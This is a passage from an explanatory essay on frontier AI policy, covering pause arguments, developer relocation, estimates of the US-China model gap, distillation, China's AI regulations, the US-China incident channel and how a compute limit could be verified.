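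A different reply is that a pause might never end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips improve slowly and investment grows quickly. If a pause stopped the growth in investment, only the slow improvement in chips would remain, and people might never get superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace thinks a permanent halt is very unlikely because people won't forget about such a valuable technology.

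Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a temporary pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that never getting advanced AI would be half as bad as extinction. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 25%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% should therefore support the pause, while someone who agrees about everything else but puts it at 50% should oppose it. Past experience is more consistent with the lower figure, since funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990 and recovered both times. But neither collapse followed an international ban, which governments might keep in force long after investors wanted to return.

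A pause might also make later progress more dangerous if companies kept buying chips during it, because they could then advance very quickly once it ended. Leicht considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about five percentage points even if nobody learned anything during it, because companies would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. Both results assume that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If haste makes researchers careless, a rush after a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress without one. The draft treaty tries to prevent such a rush by tracking the chips.

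The harder problem for a treaty is how it would end. Scientists are unlikely to agree that superintelligence is safe unless they have evidence. A halt would give them more time and reduce commercial pressure, but they could not confirm that their methods worked on a more capable model until somebody built one.

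## Would rules in one country move development to another?

A country with strict safety rules might lose its place in frontier AI because its developers move abroad, or because they stay and fall behind foreign rivals with looser rules. A government can discourage moves by regulating everyone who sells to its citizens, but that doesn't slow a Chinese company that sells mainly in China.

### What ties a developer to a place

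A company can register in another country within days, but it can't move its data centres there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that one five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. Companies can build new data centres elsewhere, though, and electricity may matter more than safety law in deciding where. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that American developers might have to relocate if they couldn't get enough power. A company that left the United States would still depend on the US government for chips, because exporters need a licence to send the most advanced ones to some countries.

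Staff are harder to move than money. The technology writer Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that researchers, including many from China, come to the United States for high salaries, plentiful compute and talented colleagues. A disclosure rule leaves all three in place, but a moratorium would make the compute much less useful, so some researchers would have less reason to stay. Capital does the least to keep development in one country. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion, but an American fund can also invest in a laboratory in Singapore.

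If a law applies to sales, the location of a developer's customers matters most. Suppose a rule costs a developer $500 million a year, and the developer earns $2 billion a year in profit from customers in that country. If the rule covers only companies with offices there, a $1 billion move pays for itself in two years. If it covers everyone who sells there, moving saves nothing, because the developer could avoid the rule only by giving up the $2 billion.

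This works less well for a small country, whose customers a developer might be willing to lose, and for models that nobody sells. A company could train a model abroad and use it only to speed up its own research. Legislators could make permission to sell depend on how the company develops all its models, but their inspectors would then need access to foreign laboratories.

### Has any developer moved?

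There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters because of an AI safety law. In May 2023, Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU, but he withdrew the threat within days, and the company later opened several European offices. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, which Abiri cites, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But Britain had no frontier AI law for them to escape, and the group emphasized shortages of capital and skilled staff in its evidence.

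Other kinds of rules have moved AI work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Both companies kept their headquarters in China. Manus, an AI agent start-up, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 while American officials were reviewing a US fund's investment in it.

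These companies moved because they couldn't get something essential at home and could get it nearby. SB 53 doesn't deprive developers of anything essential, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco. A strict cap on research compute would, and a developer might well respond by training abroad. To prevent that, the cap would have to cover an American company's research everywhere, as American sanctions often cover foreign subsidiaries.

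### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Most recent estimates put Chinese developers four to nine months behind American ones. One way to measure the gap is to take a new Chinese model and find out when an American model first did as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the first American model to beat that score was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, exactly six months earlier. The Cipher Brief reports a broader Epoch AI estimate of about seven months, and other assessments of three to six. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put the gap at four months for models with open weights, which anyone can download.

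Other figures are experts' judgments. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Wang put it at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

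Newspapers often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% worse over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Test scores can't go above 100%, so if the American model improves from 80% to 98% and the Chinese one from 70% to 96%, the gap shrinks from ten points to two, even if the Chinese company is still six months behind.

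All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. American developers use such models in their own research, and a security expert told The Cipher Brief that China, too, has models outsiders can't see.

### Open weights, copying and chips

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and posted its weights less than two weeks later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, calling K3 the best open-weight model at the time. No American rule can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. If a later Chinese open-weight model could help someone make a virus, an American limit would have delayed that danger by only a few months.

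Customers can also switch to Chinese AI without any developer moving, because some Chinese models have open weights. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies using these models, according to a congressional report that The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If safety rules made American models more expensive or delayed their release, more companies might choose Chinese ones.

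Some of China's progress comes from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce them. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who consider it one reason among several.

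A shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. Estimates of America's total AI compute range from seven to ten times China's. Export controls are one cause, and lower spending is another. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that America's greater compute would remain a lasting advantage. The first prediction looks premature, since Chinese models were still months behind late in 2026.

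### Would a delay use up the lead?

The simplest calculation subtracts the delay from the lead and assumes China continues at the same speed. Most estimates of the lead fall between four and eight months. The second row of the table uses the upper end of Lifland's estimate for waits of 60 to 90 days.

| American delay | If the lead is 4 months | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One 90-day delay | 1 month ahead | 5 months ahead |
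| A 90-day wait for every new model, causing a 5-month delay | 1 month behind | 3 months ahead |
| A one-year delay | 8 months behind | 4 months behind |

On these figures, American companies could delay once for 90 days and stay ahead. Repeated waits might use up a short lead, and a year's delay would certainly put them behind. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far longer than the lead would last, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei puts more weight on what a domestic law could achieve.

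But if American companies slowed down, China would probably slow down too, because it would have less to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important figure is how large the gap would be in that case. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means.

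Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind its American competitors, which then stop development for a year. The Chinese company advances as fast as the Americans did before the pause while it can copy their models, but only half as fast on its own. If copying continues, it catches up in six months, has nothing left to copy, and makes three months' worth of progress in the remaining six. It ends the year three months ahead, rather than the six months it would have led by at full speed. If the Americans had prevented all copying from the first day of the pause, the Chinese company would have needed the whole year to catch up.

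Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, arguing that America's real advantage is compute rather than a few months' head start. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also uses a square-root relationship between compute and research speed.

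The same relationship applies to the 15% cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose. Suppose both companies spend 64% of their compute on research, and the American one then cuts its share to 15%. Its research compute would fall from 3.5 times its rival's to 0.82 times, and its speed would fall to about 91% of its rival's. It would lose only about a month of its lead each year.

However, if American companies really do research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have been growing quickly, and most measures suggest it hasn't. Copying is a likely explanation, in which case the compute advantage protects the lead only if American companies stop rivals from copying or stealing their work. Parrack recognises the danger and argues that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. It might also prevent setbacks such as OpenAI's cancelled release.

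Parrack expects the United States to be able to run far more AI than China, even without a lead in research. If China has one unit of compute and America has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left for running its models and America has 8.5, or 17 times as much. But this assumes that Americans can coordinate. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies compete with one another.

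### Does dropping safety rules buy a lasting lead?

Abiri, a professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that countries should put off safety rules until they have won the race. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first with few safeguards makes a country safer.

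Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American companies had far more money and chips, but knowledge spread through published models, cheaper methods and researchers changing jobs. A country that drops its safeguards may therefore gain only a few months before its rivals have the same dangerous abilities.

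Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules is weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and companies that took part found it easier to raise money. But a sandbox often relaxes ordinary rules, so its success doesn't show that adding rules is harmless. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the median drug review time then fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This is a good argument for funding a regulator properly, but it doesn't show that requiring approval is faster than not requiring it. Abiri also cites a survey of investors who wanted clearer rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

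Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody controls. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman has a similar view of the danger of uncontrolled AGI, and thinks being first will matter only in some areas. The Cipher Brief adds that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months matters little on the battlefield.

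The best reply is that past leads were short because AI was doing little of the research. Once AI does most of it, a short lead could become an enormous lead in ability. If full automation makes research ten times faster, a company that automates six months before its rival could make five years' worth of today's progress in that time. A cyberattack also might not depend on a slow-moving army. In an essay on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments could otherwise set the rules for AI and use it for large-scale repression.

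Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety might be rational if even a one-year lead were decisive, and his figures from 2024 and 2025 can't rule that out. But this argument supports less than people often claim. A leader that made five years of progress in six months would benefit only if it could control the result, and safety researchers would have the least time to keep up during those months. Anthropic's worry also supports some kinds of regulation, such as chip controls and rules that make developers protect their model weights.

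### China's own rules

China regulates AI more strictly than its rivals often claim. Its July 2023 rules require companies to file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering some chatbots to the public. Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval, according to Abiri, which is as long as Chinese companies' whole lag behind American ones. Approvals then got faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

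Beijing also had the race in mind when it dropped two proposals from its draft rules, a stricter licensing system and a requirement that chatbots' output be true and accurate. Most importantly for AGI, the 2023 rules cover services for the public and not models a company uses only for research. They mainly address political content and public order. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a framework that discusses people losing control of AI, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

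There is little sign that China would slow down on its own. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. But at about the same time, Chen Yixin, the head of China's security ministry, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. If the Chinese government fears losing control, it might accept limits if the United States did too.

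### The hotline and the Manchester Compact

The two governments have begun with a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a system of warnings with Chinese officials shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But both governments then announced the channel and a regular dialogue about AI, with the next meeting due by the end of November, in nearly identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and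 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, officials could use it to explain that the break-in wasn't a military attack. But neither statement limits what anyone may build. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years later. Developers may reach AGI in much less time than that.

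On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, whereas an agreement among democracies would leave out China. The proposal doesn't specify an amount of compute or the length of a wait, so governments could probably sign it without slowing any developer.

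### What would it take to verify a shared limit?

If two countries agreed to a limit, each would want to check that the other was complying. To verify a ban on training runs above a certain size, inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for.

Inspectors could keep a register of new chips, because only a few factories can make the best ones. They could also visit large data centres, which use so much power that they are hard to hide. Older chips and smuggled ones would be harder to find.

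The second task requires inspecting the data centre without exposing its secrets. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would also give inspectors a log of how it trained each model. The inspectors could then repeat a small, random part of the training and check whether it produced the recorded weights.

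If a country used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors checked the records of 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But they would have no chance if the country used only unregistered chips, so a complete register matters more than the number of checks.

Checks would also have to be frequent. A large cluster can finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. Inspectors who came every three months might arrive long after the model was finished and copied to another site. Some monitoring would therefore have to be continuous, using equipment that both countries trusted.

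A shared waiting period would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. Chips look much the same whether they are running a model for customers who need help with their software or for researchers building its successor. To tell the difference, Chinese inspectors might have to read Anthropic's research logs, and American inspectors might have to read DeepSeek's. The two governments are more likely to accept a limit on large training runs, which inspectors could check with less access to each company's research.
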